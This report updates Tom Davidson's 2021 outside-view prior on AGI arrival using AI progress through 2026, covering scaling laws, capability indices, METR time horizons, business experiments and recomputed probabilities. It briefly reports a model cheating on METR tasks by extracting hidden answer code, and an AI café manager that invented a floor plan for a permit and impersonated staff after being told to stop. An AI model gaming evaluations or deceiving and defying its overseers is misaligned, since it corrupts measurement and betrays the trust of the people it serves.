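# Updating outside-view estimates of when AGI arrives on AI progress since 2020

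## What is an outside-view estimate of when AGI arrives?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. An outside-view estimate of when it will arrive is based on how long comparable undertakings took, how often they succeeded, and how much effort people have already put into building AGI. An inside-view estimate is instead based on details of the technology, such as how capable current systems are, how much computing power goes into training them, and how quickly their test scores rise. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published in March 2021, contains the best-known outside-view estimate for AGI. Davidson put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%.

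### Which AGI, and which outside view

Davidson defines AGI as software that matches any human at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than hiring the human would. A single program or a collection of narrower programs working together could meet this definition.

Many people now use "AGI" for something easier to achieve. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by the kinds of test psychologists give people, but sets no limit on cost. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold,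 as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. None of these statements can confirm or refute a forecast about AI that does virtually any cognitive task for no more money than a human would cost. This report uses "AGI" in that sense from here on, because it is Davidson's definition and the one the 8% refers to.

The meaning of "outside view" has also changed. The source usually cited for the term, as in the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, is a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The term originally meant little more than reference-class forecasting, which means finding a class of similar past cases and using their statistics. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people had begun to apply the label to trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that a claim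 sounds too weird, which gave these a respectability that only reference classes had earned. He cites Davidson's reference classes as an example of the original meaning, though Davidson stretches the term slightly by also counting the effort that has gone into AI research.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. In remarks included in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised picking more than one class, comparing their statistics, and thinking further if they conflict.

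### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a forecaster should revise a probability after learning something new. The prior is the probability before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability after. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The posterior odds of one hypothesis against another equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

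Davidson illustrates the arithmetic with a toy case. A fair coin flip determines how a button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a sound; if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Someone presses the button once and hears nothing. The prior odds of heads to tails were 1 to 1. Silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2. The posterior odds are therefore about 0.2 to 1, or a 17% probability of heads. The chance that the next press makes a sound also falls, from 40.5% to about 14%.

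The chance of success on the next try, given that every try so far has failed, is called the hazard. For AGI, it is the chance that AGI arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. Each year without AGI is like a failed try. It is evidence against the hypothesis that AGI is easy to build, so it lowers the hazard for the following year.

### Davidson's calculation

Imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people take as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person receives a message giving the number of researchers who have worked on AI, the computing power (compute) those researchers have used, and whether AGI exists, with nothing about chess programs, image recognition or chatbots. In 2021, what probability should this person give to AGI arriving by some later year?

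A first estimate comes from a formula by Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone could be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they knew only that it had risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which leaves a 1/(N + 2) chance that it won't rise. Davidson applied the same formula to the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

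He then rejected the result. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first try, so in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. The isolated person may use ordinary knowledge of research, including that hugely ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year.

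Davidson's repair keeps Laplace's picture of repeated trials, each with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, but gives the forecaster four inputs to choose:

- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first unit of effort, before anyone has observed a failure;
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how fast the estimate falls as failures pile up;
- the regime start-time, the date from which to count trials, for which Davidson mostly uses 1956;
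- the trial definition, which could be a calendar year or some amount of research or compute.

Because common sense and loosely similar cases guide the choice of inputs, he calls the result a semi-informative prior.

The formula follows in two steps. Before the first real trial, the forecaster reasons as if they had already seen α successes and β failures. The expected value of p is then the share of successes, α/(α + β), and this is the first-trial probability. After n real failures the share is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α, and writing γ for the inverse of the first-trial probability, gives

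E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α).

E(p) is the forecaster's expectation of p after n failures, so it is the hazard. The γ in the denominator reflects the scepticism that was reasonable before anyone tried, and n/α reflects the scepticism added by the failures.

With Davidson's central values for calendar-year trials, γ is 300, α is 1 and n is 64. The hazard for 2021 is then 1/364, a little under 0.3%, and it falls slightly with each additional failure. When α is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials simplifies to m/(γ + n + m − 1). For the sixteen years to the end of 2036, that is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule differs only in its first-trial probability, which sets γ to 2 and gives 16/81, or 20%.

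The number of virtual successes matters less, within reasonable limits. Suppose the initial hazard is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The hazard then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the drop too small with ten and too large with a tenth for someone who knows so little about how hard AGI is, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

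### Where the first-trial probability comes from

So the result depends mostly on a number that nobody can measure. Davidson approached it through four reference classes.

Davidson considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Eleven such technologies that succeeded took a median of 75 years to complete. After roughly allowing for the failures this list leaves out, he derives a conservative estimate of 1/300 a year and an optimistic one of 1/50. The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a ceiling of about 1/130, assuming there have been two such transformations. Applying the method to everything else that scientists were trying to build in 2020 gives another ceiling. If ten fields were each pursuing a transformative technology, a first-trial probability above 1/100 would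 predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade. The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year while open, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and called all four arguments fairly weak. With calendar-year trials, the ends of that range give a 1.5% and an 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036.

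The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a decent objection to Davidson's method in the comments under Davidson's forum summary, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He suggested that Davidson might be counting the same failure twice, once through the 64 failed trials and again by classing AGI as "highly ambitious", a description that seems apt partly because 65 years of work had not produced it. Sempere noted that the Dartmouth organisers had hoped for a significant advance in one summer. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour, but conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range. If it did, the range is too low. The isolated person in the thought experiment is supposed to choose the first-trial probability without hindsight, which no real forecaster can quite do.

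### From 4% to 8%

The 4% counts only the passing of years. But the annual message also reports researchers and compute, and both had been growing unusually fast. Davidson therefore ran two more versions. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. His preferred data had AI research growing at about 11% a year, against a long-run average of 4.3% for American research as a whole, so trials come thicker than they would in a typical field. In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single system. His results for AGI by the end of 2036 were:

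| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

(The central and high compute figures give half their weight to a start date far later than 1956, which softens the penalty for past failure.)

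For the central combination, Davidson gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights by Bayes' rule, as with the red button, so a version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely lost weight because AGI did not come. This step can have odd effects, as Davidson showed in the forum discussion with a forecaster who starts with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule. By 2020 the weight on "impossible" has risen to 92%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen to 1.6%. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/100 raises that chance to 6.3%, because the absence of AGI by 2020 is then less surprising and shifts less weight to "impossible".

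The 1% comes from making cautious choices for several inputs at once, and the 18% from making bold ones, so Davidson regarded both as fairly extreme. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

The assumption of a constant chance per trial is plainly false, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1957. Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. The 4.2% estimate for calendar years rose to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The estimate rises even though more achievements are required because the isolated person doesn't learn from the annual message how many are complete, so only one could be left.

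### What Davidson left out

Davidson kept the following off the table on purpose:

- the achievements and methods of AI research, which rules out extrapolating progress or comparing AI systems with people;
- judgements about what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come;
- estimates of how much compute AGI would need, and comparisons between AI systems and the brain;
- the opinions of AI researchers about when AGI will arrive;
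- arguments from physical limits or from theorems in computer science.

An outside-view estimate of when AGI arrives uses only the history of science and technology, the inputs to AI research, the fact that AGI has not yet arrived, and the view of most relevant experts that AGI is possible in principle. It excludes even the argument that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the systems of 2021 were still some way short of it.

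To choose a first-trial probability for compute, Davidson borrowed estimates of the computation in a human lifetime of learning and in the evolution of nervous systems, which he admitted departs from the spirit of an outside view. Those estimates account for 25 of the 30 percentage points of starting weight that the central calculation gives to compute, so the 8% already includes a little inside-view evidence. The calendar-year estimate of 4% is closer to a pure outside view.

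Davidson left out so much evidence because his colleague Ajeya Cotra was writing an inside-view report at the same time. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes Cotra's approach as roughly betting that training compute is the main bottleneck and then estimating how much is necessary, whereas Davidson specified very little about how AI development works. He warned readers that his figures were not all-things-considered probabilities, and in a short appendix he sketched how the missing evidence might shift them.

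The distance between existing systems and AGI should lower the odds for the next few years. In 2021 no AI could run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research, and Davidson did not expect one to do so within a few years. The size and duration of this reduction depend on how wide the gap looks, how fast it is closing, how steady progress will be, and how much forecasters trust their own judgement on these questions. This is the only adjustment that has a numerical estimate. If a forecaster is sure that AGI will not arrive by 2025, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%.

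Surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities of AGI in the coming decades than Davidson did, which was a reason to raise his estimate. Cotra's compute model was also a reason to raise it, though only slightly. Economic history was ambiguous. Many economic models link AGI to a jump in growth. American income per head had grown at a strikingly even rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that such a jump is coming. But models fitted to the much longer history of world output tend to predict faster growth this century.

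Davidson advised taking the outside-view figure as a starting point, then asking whether the rest of the evidence points higher, lower or in no clear direction. He gave no rule for how far to move. The 8% describes what someone might reasonably have believed at the start of 2021 after hearing almost nothing about AI itself. This report asks how much AI progress since then should raise or lower that figure.

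## What has AI progress since 2020 consisted of?

Since 2020, AI systems have gained abilities that Davidson's isolated forecaster hears nothing about. At the end of that year the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but got most two-digit multiplications wrong. By July 2026 the best models often completed programming jobs that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence by Rob Wiblin, podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Much of the progress came from applying known methods with far more compute. Since late 2024, a new way of training and running the models has also contributed.

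### Scaling laws and the growth of compute

A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as they added data, compute or parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For compute C, the relationship was a power law:

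L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting loss. Some of the team's curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The improvement is very regular, but halving the loss on this curve takes about a million times more compute.

Kaplan's team concluded that most extra compute should go into bigger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that this was poor advice. They fitted the formula

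L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text. Since the two exponents are similar, the model and its training text should grow roughly in step. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, on about the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on nearly five times as much text.

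The scaling laws have held in the published evidence. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss in 2023 from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Leading companies have since kept most model sizes and losses secret, so later evidence is indirect. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was well above the company's trend. 80,000 Hours attributed the jump to ordinary scaling, because Mythos was rumoured to be about five times the size of Anthropic's previous best models. Over the next two months, Anthropic's progress seemed to return to its old rate.

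However, scaling laws predict loss, which doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. For example, nobody has a formula for how low a model's loss must be before it can manage a shop.

Each equal improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so steady progress required compute to grow exponentially, which it did. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. By its figures, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, roughly 1,600 times as many. The world's stock of available AI compute has been tripling every year, according to 80,000 Hours, and demand has grown even faster. Over the past decade, the price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year, but between December 2025 and July 2026 the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022,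 rose by half.

Better methods have also made that compute more effective. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a training run can match one from a year earlier that used nearly three times as much compute. The estimate ends in 2023 and covers only learning to predict text.

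### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Earlier models mostly answered at once. Reasoning models first write out a long chain of reasoning, which developers make more useful through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math or coding problem, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did. This works best when answers are easy to check.

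The method also uses compute inefficiently. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which step went wrong. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours reported an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this kind of training might use compute a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text. It also attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains to longer thinking, which would make much of the improvement hard to repeat. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute is feasible, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every ordinary question a hundred minutes. By July, 80,000 Hours had changed its view, and its list of the year's main evidence included the finding that longer thinking mattered less than people had believed. The companies haven't published the data that would settle the question.

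During 2025, models became much better at proofs and programs without becoming able to book a flight or organise an event. Many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would improve performance on other tasks, but it mostly didn't. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and within weeks programmers were leaving whole projects to it. 80,000 Hours attributes this to direct training on such projects, and thinks little of it came from training on mathematics.

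### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark is a poor measure of AI progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) presents a method for combining benchmarks. Epoch AI uses it to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks.

The mathematics comes from item response theory, which Epoch AI describes as a way to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

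σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be placed on one scale even though they have no benchmark in common.

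The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A point doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of useful work, so "twice as fast" refers only to progress on this scale.

On that scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI fitted both lines to its data as of 1 September 2026. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 set the highest score in the data, 162.5, in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came close in July. A summer without a new record is not a long pause, since GPT-4 led for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point. Extending the reasoning-model line to early December gives about 169, with a 90% interval of roughly 165 to 175. The data end before GPT-6 Astra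 and the other autumn releases, so they can't show whether those models stayed on the line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The paper fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and compared how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. Where progress accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Progress on WeirdML may not have accelerated because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.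 But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

Several steadily accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines, so the data can't yet distinguish a single step up in pace from a continuing acceleration. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed it in April 2024, five months before o1, and estimated the speed-up at 90%. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

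### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, took a different route. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025): the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

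P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. It describes how hard a task the model can do, and has nothing to do with how long the model works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

Until the middle of 2024 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. It has since doubled about every four. METR's current fit for the period after 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found in METR's data file on 6 October 2026. That works out at about sevenfold a year. The newest models in the file were these:

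| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
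| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The intervals are wide because few of the tasks are long. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and only five take 16 hours or more (METR, 2026). METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. The tasks also fall into about 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026), so there are fewer than 228 independent tests.

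When Metavert checked in October, METR had logged no new time-horizon measurement since May. METR had tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In its June report, METR (2026) gave a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as success, but it endorsed none of these figures. Based on other test scores and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which is consistent with the model's ECI score. So none of the leading models has a usable time horizon for autumn 2026.

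METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who, like new hires, are unfamiliar with the code, and someone who knew the code could work much faster. A 50% success rate at a given length can also combine tasks that the model always completes with tasks that it never does. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose time horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Retries can help with the inconsistent third, but a company that wanted to replace its programmers would still need someone for the tasks that the model always fails. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from very different levels.

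### Messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and end in something a program can score. Most jobs aren't like that. The agents METR tested did worse on its messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it.

Some of the gains extend to office work, so long as somebody has specified the task well. OpenAI's GDPval consists of computer-based tasks designed by experienced professionals in 44 occupations. In September 2025, human judges preferred the best models' answers to the professionals' about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, an AI grader had a less than 5% chance of preferring the human answer to one from Claude Fable 5. A human panel might be harsher on the model, but 80,000 Hours points out that AI graders also favoured the human answers less than a year earlier.

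Results are much weaker when the model has to work out what needs doing. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run, the best results rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player would make more than $60,000. In the AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real-world tasks, the models have raised $2,000 for charity, organized an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended, and started a newsletter that has 98 subscribers. The models used to forget what they were doing altogether, and now they spend too long planning and finish too little.

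Andon Labs has put AI in charge of real businesses. Mona, the AI manager of its Stockholm café, hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and broadband, and sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. Mona also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an Andon employee to seek an alcohol licence, tried again under another employee's name after being told to stop, and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a San Francisco shop run by Luna, a Claude-based manager, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well but hardly considers long-term strategy.

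These are odd experiments with one or two cases each. Most new cafés under human owners also fail, and Wiblin counts it as a partial success that the café serves coffee at all. More systematic tests have had similar results, though. AA-Briefcase, which appeared in mid-2026, gives models about a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and stakeholders who want different things. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. GDP.xlsx tests professional spreadsheet work and comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the autumn models on it, with 38.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%.

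Unlike people, models also mostly don't improve at a job during their first months in it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they struggle to learn from their own experience at a complex board game. None of these newer tests has existed long enough to support a trend line like METR's.

### Research on AI itself

AI research involves both checkable and messy work. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code its staff merged, and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. Its judgement about what to research looked weaker. Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of the cases staff had picked out because they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. 80,000 Hours notes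 that AI systems also judged which direction was better.

Most of these figures concern programming, which is only one part of AI research and takes up less of Anthropic's staff's time as Claude does more of it. Wiblin thinks that even unlimited, instant code might not double the pace of research, because the supply of chips for experiments would still limit it. In a survey, Anthropic's staff rated Claude's code as equal to their own, but 80,000 Hours notes that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

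In June, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make it possible to fully automate AI research. It had no usable time horizon for the model, so it based that judgement on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn models came out after that judgement. AI systems have produced original results in mathematics, but a proof is much easier to check than a choice of research direction.

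AI may speed up AI development even without fully automating it. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, so this speed-up would come on top of the one that arrived with reasoning models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

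The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the working. The public scores only weakly support a speed-up. The record on the ECI rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026, which is also a 1.4-fold increase. But no model set a record in the following two months, and extending the second period to mid-August lowers its rate to about 14 points a year.

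### Two rates of progress, one of them unmeasured

AI has progressed quickly on tasks that a program can mark. Straight lines describe that progress fairly well, with a steeper line since some point in 2024. On messy tasks the models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure", as 80,000 Hours puts it, and nobody can say whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidy tasks is narrowing. A vending machine's profits and the length of a programming task have no common unit, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one to improve twice as fast as the other. Wiblin ranks this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Davidson's definition requires an AI to do virtually any cognitive task as cheaply as a person, including running the café, so the gap matters more under his definition than under looser ones.

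## What does the 2021 calculation give at the end of 2026?

It gives a lower number. With calendar-year trials and Davidson's central inputs, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4.2% at the end of 2020 and is 2.6% at the end of 2026. His full weighted combination falls from about 8% to somewhere between 3% and 5%, depending mostly on how much larger training runs become. None of this uses evidence about what AI can do. The isolated forecaster has received six more annual messages, and AGI didn't exist in any of them. (This assumes that it won't arrive in the last few weeks of December.)

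### Six more failures

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next T years after n years of failure is

T/(β + n + T),

where β is the number of virtual failures, which is 299 when the first-trial probability is 1/300. At the end of 2020 this was 16/379, or 4.2%. Since then n has risen from 64 to 70 and T has fallen from 16 to 10, which gives 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominator stays the same because it includes every year up to 2036, past or future.

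Almost all of the fall comes from the shorter window. Cutting T from 16 to 10 without adding any failures already brings the estimate down to 2.7%. The six failures take off another 0.04 percentage points. They lower the hazard from 1/364 to 1/370, so a forecaster who looks 16 years ahead from today, to the end of 2042, still gets 4.2%. Other first-trial probabilities show the same pattern:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2026 | AGI by 2042, seen from end of 2026 |
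|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% | 18% |

Six years without AGI are strong evidence only under Laplace's rule, which gave AGI a higher chance of arriving soon. The central version gave a 98.4% chance that 2021 to 2026 would pass without AGI, so that outcome provides little new information. This remains true when the model's other settings are changed. With half a virtual success, the estimate for 2036 falls from 3.6% to 2.2%, and if AGI requires two independent achievements, it falls from 5.4% to 3.4%.

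So seventy years of failed attempts are a weak argument for long timelines, as Davidson pointed out in 2021. In his framework, past failure can rule out a very high estimate, but an estimate near 1% requires a starting assumption, as of 1956, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

### From 8.0% to 4.6%

Davidson's full combination gave 8.0%, or 4.6% for a forecaster who was already sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025. Being sure of that took some judgement about the technology at the time. We now know that AGI did not arrive by then, so 4.6% is the published model's answer as of a year ago.

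The two figures imply that the model assigned a probability of about 3.6% to AGI arriving between 2021 and 2025, which is high for five years out of sixteen. With calendar-year trials alone, the estimate would have fallen by less than a third over the same period, from 4.2% to 2.9%, whereas the combined estimate fell by over two-fifths. This suggests that Davidson forecast that compute would grow fastest in the early years.

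The estimate fell during the fastest progress in the history of the field because the annual messages record only whether AGI has arrived. They would have been the same if language models had never improved on GPT-3. Part of the original 8% was the probability that AGI would arrive in years that have now passed, and the messages give no reason to move that probability to the years that remain.

The messages do report inputs, though, and the 8% depended on forecasts of those inputs that one can now check.

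### Researchers

Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers grew by 11% a year, but he had no direct count of them. Attendance at the largest conferences had grown by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, AI publications in OECD data by only 3% a year over the decade to 2019, and peer-reviewed papers, the proxy he preferred, by 11.4% a year over two decades. These proxies differ too much to establish whether 11% was right for the years before 2020, let alone the years since.

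Davidson set the first-trial probability for researcher-years so that a field growing at 4.3% a year would get the same result as the calendar-year calculation. A field growing at 11% a year has about 2.5 times as many trials in each year. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 159 and the following 16 as 40, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8.0%. Moving the present to the end of 2026 lowers that probability to 5.0%.

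If headcount has instead grown by 21% a year since 2020 and continues to, the estimate for 2036 is 7.9%. At 3% a year, it is 3.0%. A temporary hiring boom would also raise the estimate, because the larger workforce would keep adding researcher-years quickly compared with the existing total. With 21% growth up to 2026 and 11% afterwards, the estimate is 6.1%.

AI agents now write much of the code at the leading companies, so someone could reasonably want to count them as researchers. That would add trials, but it would also use evidence about what AI can do, which the method excludes.

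### Compute

The compute forecasts are easier to check, and they were too low. Davidson considered three figures for the cost of the largest training run by 2036: $100 million (conservative), $1 billion (central) and $100 billion (aggressive). He put very slightly more weight on $100 million than on $100 billion.

The largest runs passed that figure more than a decade early. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of, say, $400 million would reach $1 billion in about nine months and $100 billion in under four and a half years.

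Chips have also improved faster than expected. Davidson assumed that a dollar would buy 100 times more compute in 2036 than in 2020, an increase of 33% a year. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

Some much larger spending figures include more than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of the spending.

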